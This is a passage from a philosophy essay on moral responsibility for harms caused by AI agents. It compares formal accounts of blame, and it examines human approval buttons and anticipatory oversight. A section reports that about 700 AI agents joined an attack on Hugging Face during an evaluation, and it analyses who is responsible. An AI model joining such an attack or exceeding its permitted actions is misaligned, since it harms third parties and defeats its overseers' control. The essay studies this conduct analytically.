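We can compare these definitions with a unary test of whether the agent's own reasons-responsive process produced the act. In each case below, the robot selects the ramp and spills the medicines. It would have selected the lift if its sensors had shown that the load was unstable, provided nothing interfered.

The lift works normally in the first case. In the second, a fault that the robot hasn't detected would have sent it up the ramp even if it had selected the lift. In the third, a filter has removed the lift from its options, and we can assume only the ramp is left. The chance of a spill is still 0.6 on the ramp and 0.1 in the lift, and the costs are equal.

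| Test | Lift works | Hidden fault | Only the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary test | Met | Met | Met |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | 0.5 | 0.5 on the robot's information, 0 on the facts | 0 |
| Beckers | Met | Met | Not met |
| Naumov and Tao | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The robot fails the strategy test even in the first case because the lift carries a 10% chance of a spill, so the robot could not have guaranteed that the medicines would arrive safely. If the lift were perfectly safe, the robot would pass the test in that case but not in the others. The test requires that the agent could have prevented the outcome with certainty, which suits a vote or a launch procedure better than an act with uncertain results.

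Under the contrastive definitions, too many agents can also escape blame. Suppose an engineer installed the filter in the third case, knowing that the robot would take the ramp anyway. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the robot's degree of blame is zero because the filter left it no alternative. The engineer's is zero too, because the chance of a spill was 0.6 with or without the filter. If the engineer had instead thought an unfiltered robot was equally likely to take either route, the chance of a spill without the filter would have been 0.35, and the engineer's degree of blame 0.25.

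The unary test avoids the double excuse because it doesn't let the filter cancel the robot's part in what happened. But it doesn't distinguish a robot that ignored a much safer route from one that had no other route. An engineer who wants to know what to change would learn more from the formula. We need both kinds of test to know who brought about a harm and who could have made it less likely.

### The Hugging Face incident

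In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and the other 500 or so did not.

If the attack would have gone ahead with one fewer agent, no agent could have prevented it just by staying out. By Naumov and Tao's definition, an agent would be responsible only if it had another way to stop the attack, such as alerting a person who could shut everything down. If no agent had one, there is a responsibility gap of the kind they describe, however many agents took part.

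Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a similar result for each agent but a different one for the group. They discuss fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. A fisherman who expects the others to overfish has a low degree of blame, because limiting his own catch would probably change nothing. The fishermen have a degree of blame close to 1 if they are treated as a single agent, because together they could have saved the stocks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it disconcerting that the individual degrees of blame could add up to much less than the group's.

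They suggest dividing the group's blame using an earlier measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern. On this measure, a member's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other members who would have to change what they did before this member's act made the difference. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before one voter's choice decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. To apply this to the 700 agents, we would need to know how many of them the attack required, and the published counts don't include that number. It's also unclear whether the agents could have acted together, as fishermen can by agreeing on a quota.

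The unary test applies to each agent separately, however many others joined in. An agent passes if its own process led it to take part and would have responded to a good reason not to. Some of the 700 might pass, such as an agent that would have stopped on learning that the target was a real company, while others might fail because they would have carried on whatever they learned. Even an agent that passes would be morally responsible only if it also met further conditions, such as understanding why the attack was wrong.

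The 500 agents that stayed out may not have refrained, so we can't infer from their case that the other 700 could have refrained. An agent might have stayed out because it had already finished its work, never learned of the attack or lacked the access it needed. It would then be like the dinner guest who never knew about the cake. We can't tell from the counts how many of the 500 knew that they could join and held back, and it could be anywhere from none to all of them.

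To find out, investigators would need a record for each agent showing whether it was running at the time, what it had learned about the attack, and whether its tools and permissions would have let it join. Any text in which the agent considered joining and decided against it would also help, though such text may not accurately report what caused the agent's behaviour. If investigators had a saved copy of the agent, they could also test it with the apparent reason for holding back removed. If the copy then joined in, the agent had probably refrained for that reason.

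Even if all 500 had refrained, that wouldn't show that each of the 700 could have refrained at the moment it joined. As with AISI's repeated runs, the agents may have been in different circumstances.

Whether agents that stayed out of the attack on the company deserve credit depends on what we expected of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure praise by comparing an act with a default, which is usually doing nothing. An agent that did nothing would then earn no praise, just as we don't praise Bob for not shooting Tom. If the default were what most agents did, staying out would earn some praise. Doing nothing seems the better default, since we shouldn't come to expect agents to attack a company just because most of them did.

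The people who decided to run the agents in that evaluation could have chosen other conditions or not run it at all, so both accounts still allow us to hold them responsible for that decision. However many agents were involved, whether those people are also to blame for the attack depends on what they knew, what they should have expected and what precautions they took.

### Approving what one cannot stop

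Organisations often respond to worries about learned agents by having a person approve the agents' actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour in a researcher's correspondence. If she approved every message, there would be little point in having the agent. If she only reviewed the overall pattern afterwards, she might discover too late that the agent had turned away a student who needed supervision.

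Some overseers can approve an action but can't in practice stop it. Suppose the robot asks the porter to approve a trip up the ramp. The porter sees that the load is badly stacked but presses "approve" anyway, and the medicines spill. In one version of the system, the porter's approval starts the trip, but a timer would have started it a few seconds later if the porter had refused. In another, the robot sets off whatever the porter does, and the button only records the approval.

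| Account | Approval starts the trip | Approval is only a record |
|---|---|---|
| Unary test | Responsible for the trip | Responsible only for approving it |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | No blame for the spill | No blame for the spill |
| Beckers | Responsible for the spill | Not responsible for the spill |
| Naumov and Tao | Not responsible for the spill | Not responsible for the spill |

Refusing would have made no difference to the risk in either system, so the porter is not responsible under the two accounts that require making a difference or being able to prevent the spill. The verdicts of the unary test and Beckers's definition depend on what the button does. If it starts the trip, the porter is like the learner driver in Fischer's dual-control car, but if it only makes a record, the porter isn't steering. On every account, we can still criticise the porter for approving a dangerous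 trip, because the porter could have refused.

The robot's log would look the same in both systems, with the porter's name beside the trip. Baum and colleagues warn that such documents can make it look as if someone was in control, whether or not anyone was. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems should be able to override the system's output and interrupt its operation, for example with a stop button. The porter can do neither, so an approval in the log isn't evidence of that kind of oversight.

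Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent starts work. The person who deploys it specifies its purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it must weigh, and when it must ask for help. Afterwards she checks what it did and revises the specification. They want the agent's behaviour to track her reasons, meaning that it would have been different if her reasons had been. This resembles guidance control, except that the reasons belong to the deployer rather than to the agent whose behaviour tracks them.

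This person is answerable for harms that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. Being answerable means owing an explanation to those affected, and she is to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. A critic might object that she had no opportunity to prevent a harm she could not have foreseen. In reply, Baum and colleagues follow Kiener in distinguishing two kinds of opportunity. Even if she had no chance to stop the particular action, she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type.

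This account doesn't require fault, but it does require an alternative, which is an earlier act of her own that need not have prevented the harm. This makes it much easier to find someone who is answerable than Matthias supposed, but only because the account requires less. His gap concerned blame and legal liability as well as explanations, and Baum and colleagues leave open who must pay compensation. They also set aside cases with many agents or several people in charge, so we can't apply their account to the Hugging Face incident without extending it.

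In the hospital, the person with the earlier opportunity is probably the manager, who set the robot's limits or failed to. The porter was given a button but no say in those limits. If the manager's instructions were reasonable but the software couldn't follow them, the company that made the robot must answer for the spill too. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided, so the manager and the company may each be fully answerable. They also think that a system nobody can properly oversee should not be deployed yet. The manager could have delayed deployment even if the porter could never have stopped the robot.
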